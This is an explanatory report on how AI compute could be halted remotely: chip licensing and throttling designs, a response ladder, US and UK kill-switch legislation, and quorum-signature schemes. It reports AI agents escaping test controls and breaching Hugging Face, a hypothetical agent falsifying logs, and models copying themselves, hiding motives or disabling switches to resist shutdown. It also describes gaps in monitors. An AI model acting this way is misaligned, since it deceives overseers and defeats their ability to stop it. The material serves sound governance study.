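# Speed and checks in the emergency remote shutdown of AI compute

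## How AI compute can be stopped from a distance

AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems, and the data centres that house those chips. If an AI system slips out of human control, or someone is using it to do serious harm, one remedy is to stop the compute it runs on. A halt is any ordered stop or slowdown, partial or complete, of AI compute or of a model running on it. Remote disablement is a halt made from a distance, either by sending the chips a command or by withholding a permission they need. The operator is the company that runs the AI system or the data centre and would have to carry out the order.

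An AI system that is breaking into hospital networks leaves little time for consultation, but anyone able to stop thousands of chips within minutes can also do it by mistake or to hurt a competitor. Emergency powers have long posed this kind of problem. Proposals differ mainly over who should be able to order a shutdown: a single office, several parties who must agree, a single office whose orders lapse unless others confirm them, or the companies themselves. Choosing among them requires knowing roughly what physical steps an order would trigger, how long each step takes, and how much of the necessary equipment exists.

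### Where AI systems run

Modern AI systems run on accelerators, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs. One widely used model, the H100, has 80 billion transistors. Data centres connect thousands of these chips with fast links so they can work on one job.

Developers train a model by having chips adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months. Running the model afterwards, whether to answer a question or to direct an agent that acts on other computers, uses the finished weights and takes far less compute. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on cutting the power to AI systems, concludes that many more places can run a given system than could have trained it, and that those places tend to be smaller and harder to spot. A training run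 is therefore an easier target for a shutdown than a finished model, which may be running in rented space that few people know about.

If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* explains that turning off a phone does not affect the AI system it connects to, because the most powerful systems run in corporate data centres. A data centre has no single off switch either. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies can switch off individual servers, but strong AI systems spread across many computers at once.

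### A command, or a permission that lapses

A chip can be disabled remotely in two ways. In the first, someone sends a signal that makes the chip stop or slow down, and the chip keeps running unless that signal arrives. In the second, the chip needs a time-limited licence to run normally, and it stops or slows down if the licence expires without being renewed.

A command is quicker, provided it gets through. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown locations, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. His design therefore works like the handle that a train driver must keep holding down. It puts thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, on each chip, and every block controls some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of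 data. Each block goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's "usage allowance" stands at zero and the operation it controls is off.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number for one use only, and the chip passes it to the authoriser, probably by way of the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid for that nonce alone, and sends it back.
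4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its own circuitry. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every authorised operation subtracts one. At zero, the block halts the operation it controls until another licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from replaying an old licence. The large number of blocks is meant to defeat tampering. Petrie aims to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. If any part of the chip is faulty, the overall calculation goes wrong, so a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. The blocks would take up little of the chip's area. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or some 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, which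 is 0.5% of the number in an H100.

The allowance is measured in operations, not hours, so a busy chip runs out sooner than an idle one. It starts at zero each time the chip powers on, so a chip that loses power even briefly needs a fresh licence to resume work.

Petrie's licences last too long for a halt that has to come within minutes. If the connection to the authoriser fails, every chip that depends on it will eventually stop, so he proposes licences long enough (he suggests days) for somebody to restore contact, if necessary by satellite link or by carrying storage devices to the site. A refusal to renew would therefore take days to stop the chips. This delay matters less against the main adversary he designed for, a well-funded group trying to unlock 10,000 or more chips in secret. Against a system that is already doing damage, a lapsing licence is more useful as a backstop for chips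 that no command can reach. The same licensing could also require several parties to sign each renewal. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be.

Another drawback of a complete stop is that it also stops everything else on the chip. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, instead propose slowing the chip by a chosen amount. Their four controls all act on how the chip handles memory, because its arithmetic units can't compute while they wait for data. The first shrinks the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share. The second delays each request to that cache, the third limits how often the cache may reply, and the fourth restricts access to the small memory inside each core.

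Which control works depends on what the model is doing. A language model first reads its input in one heavy burst of arithmetic ("prefill"), then writes its answer piece by piece ("decode"), fetching data from memory throughout. In simulation, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed prefill by 80% and decode by only 3%, while multiplying the cache's delay by eight slowed decode by 80% and prefill by 3%. Slowing both phases would take at least two of the controls together. Ma and Forzani also ran six ordinary non-AI programs under the same restrictions. Most slowed far less than the language model did, but switching off computing cores slowed nearly everything.

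Each control changes its setting in a single clock cycle, and the slowest one Ma and Forzani timed takes about 80,000 cycles to settle. They give this as roughly 50 milliseconds, but at the clock speed they quote it is nearer 57 microseconds. Either figure is negligible compared with the time a person takes to make a decision. The shutdown order could come from a detector on the chip or from a trusted outside authority. If it comes from outside, the chip must first verify a cryptographic signature, and they expect this check to account for most of the delay in triggering.

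The results come only from a simulator modelled on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and no one has built the controls into silicon. Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an AI system or a human adversary may try to block the outside command that triggers them. A system slowed by 80% can also still do in five hours what it would have done in one, though the delay may give enough time for an investigation or a more complete halt.

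### Six rungs, from monitoring to the power grid

Chips are only one of the places to intervene. Colgan and colleagues arrange responses to an out-of-control AI system on a six-rung ladder, ending with the most costly and least precise. In the table below, the deployer is the firm that puts a developer's model into use, and the last column adds each rung's status at the end of 2026.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it can fail | State at the end of 2026 |
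|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough | In use, with known gaps |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from the network, or withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about | In use |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control | In use within companies |
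| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time | Available if the operator agrees |
| 5 | Compelled disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre landlords | One missed path is enough; the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both | No tested procedure |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses compute abroad | No swift lawful route |

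The first three rungs are already ordinary company practice, and almost all real experience comes from them, though it involves controlling access to models rather than disabling chips. OpenAI has an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. The company rebuilt its response system after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents escaped their intended controls during a test and broke into Hugging Face's AI platform. On the second rung, Axios reports that the software firm MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, either for one request or for a whole company account. Cloud providers also routinely suspend customers' accounts, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes as deployable today. Suspending an account does not stop chips that a company keeps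 on its own premises, and a customer can move to a provider in another country.

Colgan and colleagues identify four ways the early rungs can fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to; the AI system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it; or people may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in a rented data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm false logs. The developer's contract gives it no control over the adapted agent, and no one has a full list of the credentials the agent has created. They argue that all four failures would rarely happen together by chance, but that a capable adversary would try to cause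 them all.

That leaves the building and its power supply, where the physical obstacle is as serious as the legal one because large data centres have generators. In July 2026 a transmission line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, home to the world's densest concentration of data centres, caused data centres there to switch to backup power. Demand on the grid fell by more than 3 gigawatts within seconds, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026), but the computers kept working. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, points to a precedent from 2024 on the same regional grid.

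The federal government has one emergency power over data centres' electricity, but using it doesn't stop their chips. BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* describes an Energy Department order of 30 June 2026 that can put large facilities in the region it covers on their own generators when the grid runs short. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to shut down a data centre against its operator's wishes is through the courts, and they conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They add that every option is unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

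This ladder does not include chip-level remote disablement. It would sit close to the fourth rung, except that it could work even if the data centre operator was unwilling to help or could not be reached. This is most of its appeal, and also why control over it is so contentious.

### Laws and chips as of December 2026

In the United States, the closest thing to a legal basis for remote shutdown is a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced on 23 July. Under the bill, companies that develop the most powerful AI systems would need a working way to slow, pause or turn off those systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The bill was still in a House committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), although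 Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the session. If passed, it would regulate AI models rather than compute. The German broadcaster DW explains that the "switch" would involve a company disabling or slowing a number of technical processes, without a physical device.

A second bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would create a federal department that could order dangerous AI systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. It is also in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed mandatory kill switches among the ideas in circulation, but described the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Export controls drew more activity at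 the end of the year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Export controls in their usual form restrict who may buy chips and have no effect on chips that are already running.

Remote shutdown built into the chips is no further along. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and classed both embedded off-switches and remote disablement as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Some of the necessary parts exist. The H100 can prove to a remote party which software it started with, using keys that Nvidia fuses into it at the factory, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock with a licence. Ansari also describes a scheme from the research institute RAND under which a GPU would drop to 1% of its performance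 when its licence expired. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed operating licences for AI chips in 2024 and acknowledged that existing technology would need hardening against determined attackers.

A chip with a governance switch could conceivably have shipped since April, but hardware timelines make this unlikely, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has publicly refused to build one. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such a chip, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. On those figures, a programme that started in December 2026 would reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, any remote halt has to go through people and software at the companies.

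### Where the time goes

It helps to divide the time from the start of the danger to the halt into five stages:

time to halt = detection + judgement + authorisation + transmission + execution

Detection ends when a monitor or a person notices something. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face, which would have been ample time to respond. But when Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, half of the attacks never triggered it and only eight triggered it every time. Shortening the later stages does not help if nobody notices the danger.

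Judgement is the time it takes whoever receives the alarm to conclude that it is real and serious enough to act on. OpenAI limits this stage by requiring responders to suspend the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Authorisation is the time from that conclusion to a valid order. It includes finding and convincing anyone else who must approve, so the time a second approver spends reviewing the evidence again counts as authorisation rather than judgement. Transmission is the time the order takes to reach the machines, and execution is the time they then take to stop or slow down.

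Approvals lengthen only the third of the five stages, so how much they matter depends on how long the other four take, which differs between the two forms of remote disablement. If approval by several parties takes 20 minutes, it could be most of the delay in sending a signed command to throttle once someone has judged the alarm to be real, because transmission and execution together might take a second or so. If the chips instead run on licences that last 24 hours, a refusal to renew made at a random moment takes effect 12 hours later on average, and another 20 minutes adds less than 3%. Lack of time is therefore a serious argument against requiring a second signature for a throttle command, but a weak one for such licences.

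### Late halts and wrongful halts

A late halt is a justified halt that comes too late or never comes, and a wrongful halt is one that somebody orders by mistake, on false evidence or for an improper purpose. Precautions against either tend to make the other more likely. A second approver might spot a forged log or refuse a politically motivated order, but the damage continues until that person has been reached and persuaded. Letting a single duty officer act on the first alarm should make late halts rarer, but more false alarms will lead to wrongful halts. Better detection would reduce both errors, though an AI system could undermine it by falsifying its own logs.

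The design of the hardware also shifts the balance. Throttling makes a wrongful order less harmful because work continues at reduced speed, but it makes a justified order weaker for the same reason. When communication fails, chips that halt on command keep running, so the halt comes late, whereas healthy chips that need a licence stop when it isn't renewed. This harms users as much as a wrongful halt would, even though nobody ordered it. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which protect users from a broken connection but also let a dangerous system keep working for the same number of days.

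## One office that can order a halt at once

The simplest way to control the switch is to give it to one official, such as a minister or the head of a department. That person looks at the evidence and can sign an order without anyone else's agreement. The operator must obey immediately and can object only afterwards. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed powers of this kind in 2026.

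### The case for a single office

Supporters can make three arguments for letting one official order a halt on suspicion and correct mistakes later. A dangerous system does more harm the longer it runs, including while officials collect approvals. An official can lift a mistaken halt the next day, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. And when one named person answers for both the halt and any correction, everyone knows whom to blame, while members of a committee can blame each other.

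A delay does more damage when the harm grows quickly. Suppose approvals take 20 minutes and an AI agent is spreading by copying itself. If the number of copies doubles every ten minutes, there will be four times as many when the last approval arrives, compared with about 1% more if it doubles once a day. The harm may also come in a single step. Once an agent has placed one working copy on machines that the order does not reach, stopping the original achieves much less, and this could happen during any delay. But if the company took a week to notice the problem, another 20 minutes will rarely change the outcome.

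The claim about reversibility can be put as a rule for when to act. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the harm that a halt would prevent if it is, and W the cost of a halt if it isn't. Halting is the better choice on average when

p × C > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W / (W + C).

If a justified halt prevents 99 times as much harm as a wrongful halt causes, the official should act on any alarm with more than a 1% chance of being real. This is a good argument for a sensitive trigger, but alarms that barely clear that threshold are false about 99 times in 100, so an office that follows the rule could spend much of its time stopping systems that are doing nothing wrong. Some of the harm is also permanent, since a hospital cannot recover the hours it spends without a system it depends on. The rule also requires a reliable estimate of the chance that an alarm is real, which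 an official who holds a grudge or has been fooled by a forged log will not provide.

The rule also doesn't require the estimate to come from one person, since two officials could apply the same 1% threshold. Reversibility therefore supports acting on weak evidence, but the only reason to let one person act alone is the harm that delay could cause.

Accountability requires knowing who decided, but somebody must also find out what the official did, judge it and be able to impose a consequence. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let ministers give companies directions on national security grounds, shows how such scrutiny can weaken. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), from Parliament's official record, an MP asked in February whether some part of Parliament would be able to scrutinise even redacted directions. The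 minister answered "Yes". Nine days later he wrote that laying copies before Parliament was the government's "default position", except where national security made it impossible. An order to stop an AI system that is attacking infrastructure would be an obvious candidate for that exception.

A single office also gives an adversary only one target. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system could prevent a shutdown by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order it, and with a single office that could be just one person.

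### What American officials could do today

Colgan and colleagues found that no American office could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency. Their drafters did not foresee that something running by itself inside a building could harm people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI system could have copied itself by then.

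Colgan and colleagues' finding applies only to a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify, with no developer able to shut down the software. They think the legal and organisational obstacles might quickly be disregarded in an emergency that threatened civilisation. They also leave aside controls on the models themselves, where the government has already improvised. When Congressman Ted Lieu announced his kill switch bill, he complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, referring to an order from June 2026.

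One of the failures they list is slow agreement that control has been lost, which is an argument for a single office. But they mainly criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. An official who can sign an order in a minute still has to know where the agent is running and reach someone able to stop it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

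The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The print on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, ten days before the House received the bill as H.R. 9917. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their consent. Consultation would add only minutes if the secretary treated it as two short phone calls, but the bill does not set its length or provide for an official who can't be reached.

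The bill applies to companies that offer AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. It covers systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million to rent. Once the secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the secretary may order the company to stop the model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

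The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department must verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. Preserving the weights makes a halt reversible, because the company can later restart the same model. Two other requirements would reduce the harm from a mistaken halt. When writing the rules, the secretary must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move dependent users to a backup or an earlier version.

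Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. But a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might therefore pay nothing if it repaired the switch in that time.

The bill sets time limits for some steps and leaves others open:

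| Step | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident to the department | 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident |
| Secretary consults the two other officials | None |
| Company asks the secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force meanwhile |
| Secretary answers the request | Five days after the request; silence counts as refusal |
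| Company petitions the federal appeals court in Washington | 60 days after the order |
| Court rules on the petition | None |
| Secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the order | None |
| Order ends | None |

The most important gap, in the last row, is that nobody has a duty to reverse a wrongful halt by any particular date, even though reversing it may be technically easy. An order that the secretary makes within an hour stays in force until the secretary withdraws it or a court overturns it. The company could argue that the order is no longer proportionate once the danger has passed, but it would have to persuade the secretary or the judges.

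Reconsideration offers limited protection, because the official who made the order also decides whether it was right. If a company used its full 48 hours and then heard nothing, its request would be refused on the seventh day, even if nobody had looked at the evidence again. The appeals court is the only independent body that could overturn the order. The bill gives only the company a right to appeal there, while a hospital or bank that relied on the model would just get a notice.

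Congress would receive the secretary's reasons, which helps hold a named official to account, but the report has no deadline and could arrive long after the decision had stopped mattering. The bill also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws. The exemption has sound security reasons, but it leaves outsiders with less information for judging the secretary's decisions.

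### When the secretary could act

A single office saves time only if the law lets it act early. The bill defines four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
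- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission.

In every case, the incident must already have occurred. Some supporters describe the bill as allowing earlier action. In Lieu's announcement, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the words "credible risk" in a passage about the technical controls that companies might have to maintain, but not in the passage on emergency orders.

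How late the order comes depends on the kind of incident. If a system hides one action from its monitor, the secretary could act before anybody is hurt. The bill sets no minimum for how serious the hidden action must be, so this threshold may even be too low, as it could cover trivial lapses. But concealment is hard to prove, because a system that hides its actions well leaves little for officials to find. Where the case rests on harm, the secretary has to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage. This wait could matter most for misuse, because a model that obeys a criminal customer may not be sabotaging or concealing anything, and lawyers could dispute whether it is pursuing an unintended goal.

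The reporting rule may cause a longer delay than the trigger. Companies would have 15 days to tell the department about an incident. Many would surely report sooner, and victims or intelligence agencies might alert the department themselves. But if the department first heard from the company on the fifteenth day, skipping a second official's approval would save little time by comparison.

All four definitions also exclude whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion might cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, even though Lieu's announcement lists it as one of two recent incidents that the bill addresses. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment but doesn't define other structured testing, so lawyers could argue over whether the break-in was part of the test. A secretary who acted on such an incident could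 expect a legal challenge.

The order also could not reach some dangerous systems. The mid-sized hacking firm in Colgan and colleagues' example would probably earn less than $500 million from its agent, and the developer could not stop it. The bill also gives the secretary no power over a data centre that only rents out space. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' bill* adds that models might resist a shutdown by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that people have already caught models trying all three.

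The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As they describe it, the poll was about companies' ability to shut their systems down, not one cabinet member's power to order a shutdown. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build one for AI systems?* (2026) described the bill as stalled in September, and it was still in committee in late November. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. California is at an earlier stage. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a state bill requiring kill switches nearly two years earlier, told a panel of experts on 18 September to study how one might work.

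### Britain's last-resort clauses

British proposals take the form of amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted new clause 12 (NC12) with the campaign group ControlAI, and eleven other MPs from several parties sponsored it. In ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel argues that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike" in the harm it causes, and that the country's lack of preparation is untenable.

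UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) gives the full wording of NC12. The clause would allow the government to make regulations that let a Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys, but it would not itself create that power. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach of an important network, and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk. The clause does not require the minister to consult anyone.

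This trigger could work earlier than the American bill's trigger, which is based on harm. A breach must have happened, or the minister must reasonably believe one has, but the disaster that might follow need only be reasonably likely. The clause expressly covers misuse by people as well as systems acting by themselves. Because the order can go to the data centre, it could reach a rented site like the one in Colgan and colleagues' example, if the site is in Britain.

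NC12 also has more detailed provisions for carrying out an order. Under the regulations, data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, the minister would have secure channels for sending a direction, and regular drills would check that operators could receive and follow it. Failure to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence. H.R. 9917 does not mention drills.

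A remote switch is dangerous if the wrong person gains control of it. Hansard records that when the Commons debated NC12 and many other amendments on 16 June, one MP recalled that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses bought from China, which could have disabled their public transport. NC12's requirement for secure channels is aimed at part of this risk, but it would not stop the minister from misusing the switch.

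The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a direction, with reasons, and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. This is much firmer than the American bill, which sets no deadline for its report to Congress. But neither the report nor the debate would end the halt, and the clause sets no date for it to expire. Before reopening, the data centre would have to complete an incident report and take measures to prevent a recurrence. These requirements make sense after a real emergency, but after a false alarm they could keep every customer of the data centre waiting while the operator completes them.

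The clause gives operators weaker rights than press coverage has suggested. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that the government would have to give data centres as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. The clause requires the government to give written notice of action it has already taken, as soon as reasonably practicable, and only when it uses a separate set of enforcement powers. Ministers could use those powers, which include closing premises and turning off systems, when they reasonably believed that an operator had broken the regulations or was about to. The High Court could then confirm, vary or cancel the requirements and order compensation. On a literal reading, an operator that obeyed the original direction would get neither the notice nor this route to court, though it could presumably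 still seek ordinary judicial review.

UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the Bill was in the House of Lords by late August. It evidently did not include NC12, because peers were soon asking for the same kind of power. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled his own version in early September, arguing that the government lacked a clear legal power to direct an emergency shutdown. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that his amendment covered both AI systems and data centres, and that he wanted to halt a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". If the wording matched that aim, ministers could act earlier than under NC12, which requires a breach first. The press accounts do not mention any rules on notice, drills or appeals to the High Court.

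The government rejected the idea on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson said companies were responsible for the safety of their products, and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work and the Bill's cyber defences. Officials did not rule out further targeted, proportionate measures.

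The point about other countries is a strong reason not to expect too much from a British switch. Britain depends largely on foreign models, and a minister in London cannot close a data centre in Virginia. The point is weaker in the situation that ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, described to support NC12, in which attackers are using a data centre in Britain. Stopping that site could end or at least slow the attack, even if the same model remained available abroad. The companies' responsibility for safety also does not settle who should act when one of them fails. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, told ITPro that emergency powers were necessary but solved only half the problem, because Britain relied too much on foreign technology. His company would gain from a move to domestic suppliers.

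On 19 October the government tabled its own AI amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help establish how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and apply sanctions. She also complained that the government had introduced it at the last stage for substantive amendments, so that 26 October would likely be the only real chance for either House to scrutinise it. As both accounts describe it, the amendment covers investigating and testing AI systems but includes no power to shut them down.

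## Several approvals, to stop the chips or to keep them running

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult two other officials before ordering a halt, but neither could prevent it. A quorum rule would instead give each of the three a vote. Such a rule, written m of n, lets an action take effect only if at least m of n named parties approve it. With a 2-of-3 rule, the secretary would need one other official's approval, and the other two officials could together order a halt that the secretary opposed.

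### The case against a single holder

Very few companies design and manufacture the most advanced AI chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give this concentration as one reason governments can regulate compute. It also means a switch built into one leading chip design could reach a large share of the world's AI compute. Anyone who controlled that switch alone could shut down AI systems used by hospitals, banks and laboratories in many countries at once.

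Requiring several approvals is meant to keep any single official, company or thief from having the power to shut down AI chips. A minister might use it against a company that had embarrassed the government, and a thief with one stolen key could demand a ransom. Sastry and colleagues add that an AI system outside human control might use a remote switch to disable computing infrastructure. If a shutdown needed approval from three of five parties, the minister, thief or AI system would have to persuade, deceive or steal from three of them.

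The switch could also be abused to target particular users. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a government that issues a separate operating licence for each device can restrict particular users at will, whereas a rule programmed into every chip would generally treat all users alike. This matters most between countries. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because a single holder would have leverage that many states would refuse to accept. Such a switch might therefore be possible only if its quorum spans several countries.

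Emergencies unfold just as fast when several people must approve a decision. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that finding the hardware a rogue AI is running on could be very difficult, so approvers might have to agree on which hardware to shut down as well as on the danger.

### Signatures that the chip counts

A law can require three officials to agree, but an engineer with access to the command system might still send the order alone. Putting the rule into the chip closes that route. Each approver has a private key for signing, and the chip stores the matching public keys. A chip could check a 3-of-5 halt order like this:

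1. Someone drafts an order that names the chips, the action and the time, and includes a number for one use only.
2. Each approver who agrees signs that same text with a private key.
3. The chip compares every signature with its stored public keys and discards any that do not match.
4. The chip counts the remaining signers, each of them once.
5. If the count reaches three, the chip obeys. Otherwise it carries on as before.

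Step 4 stops one official from signing three times. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), which deals with human decisions about halted AI agents, applies the same rule in its quorum scheme. According to the paper, a signature proves who approved a decision, so the signer cannot deny it later, but anyone with a valid key can sign a malicious order. Requiring several signers protects against a bad order, while the signatures mainly help whoever investigates afterwards.

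A chip also cannot detect that somebody has stolen a key. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) notes that stolen keys satisfy any rule that only counts signatures, and proposes a second check. Each member also holds one share of a secret, and a minimum number of shares produces a "seal" valid for only one operation. Fewer shares reveal nothing about it. This stops a thief who has only the signing keys, but probably not one who controls the computers where members keep both their keys and their shares.

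Members can also use a threshold signature, in which they jointly compute one ordinary-looking signature. The chip then makes a single check, which would suit Petrie's design, where thousands of tiny circuits on each chip check licences independently. But a threshold signature usually doesn't show which members took part, so a reviewer would have to find that out from other records.

The quorum has to cover every other way of stopping the chips. A company that could install new firmware (the chip's built-in software) by itself could remove the rule requiring several approvals. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) would require several parties to sign each firmware update, and would let an update change the list of parties and the number of votes required. This would let the group replace an approver, but if three votes out of five were enough for an update, three members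 could also expel the other two.

Petrie later chose the opposite and fixed the public keys in the circuitry. This stops anyone from rewriting the list, but it also prevents the replacement of an approver whose government has collapsed. He warns that if someone destroyed every key used for signing licences, the chips would stop for good, and he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. If all five approvers had to sign each licence, losing just one key would stop the chips for good.

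All these checks assume that the owner cannot tamper with the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) surveys the sealed enclosures that might protect such hardware and concludes that a state could probably break into the best current ones. A quorum's order may therefore have no effect on an owner who has a government's help.

### Permissive action links

Sastry and colleagues propose that several parties share control over a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs and the riskiest uses of finished models. The chips would begin a job only after all the parties had signed it. They compare this to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, which they describe as requiring several authorised people to unlock a weapon. Such systems reduce the risk that one person acts by mistake or out of malice, and make those who do act more accountable.

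The comparison with nuclear weapons supports requiring several approvals to run AI chips much better than it supports requiring several approvals to stop them. A nuclear weapon stays locked unless people act, so if one keyholder is asleep, nothing happens, which is the safe outcome in peacetime. If AI chips run until somebody stops them, a sleeping keyholder leaves the dangerous system running. Developers can also plan a training run months ahead and collect the signatures in time, while an emergency comes without notice.

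Sastry and colleagues have doubts even about the start switch, which they call speculative and possibly justified only in extreme scenarios. It spreads power because no one can start a dangerous job alone, but it also gives enormous power to each party that can refuse. Sastry and colleagues note that well-intentioned vetoes have often blocked desirable progress in other fields. The parties would also need to know enough about a job to judge it, and some of the details could be commercially sensitive. The same problem would arise in an emergency if a company had to send its internal logs to five governments before any of them would sign.

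As of April 2026, Ansari had found no prototype of shared control over training runs. He rates the idea "speculative", the lowest of the four grades in his review, and lists the open questions: how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, how long to wait for one who does not respond, and how much delay the signatures add. He found that schemes for shared authority to disable chips had been "proposed conceptually but not designed in detail".

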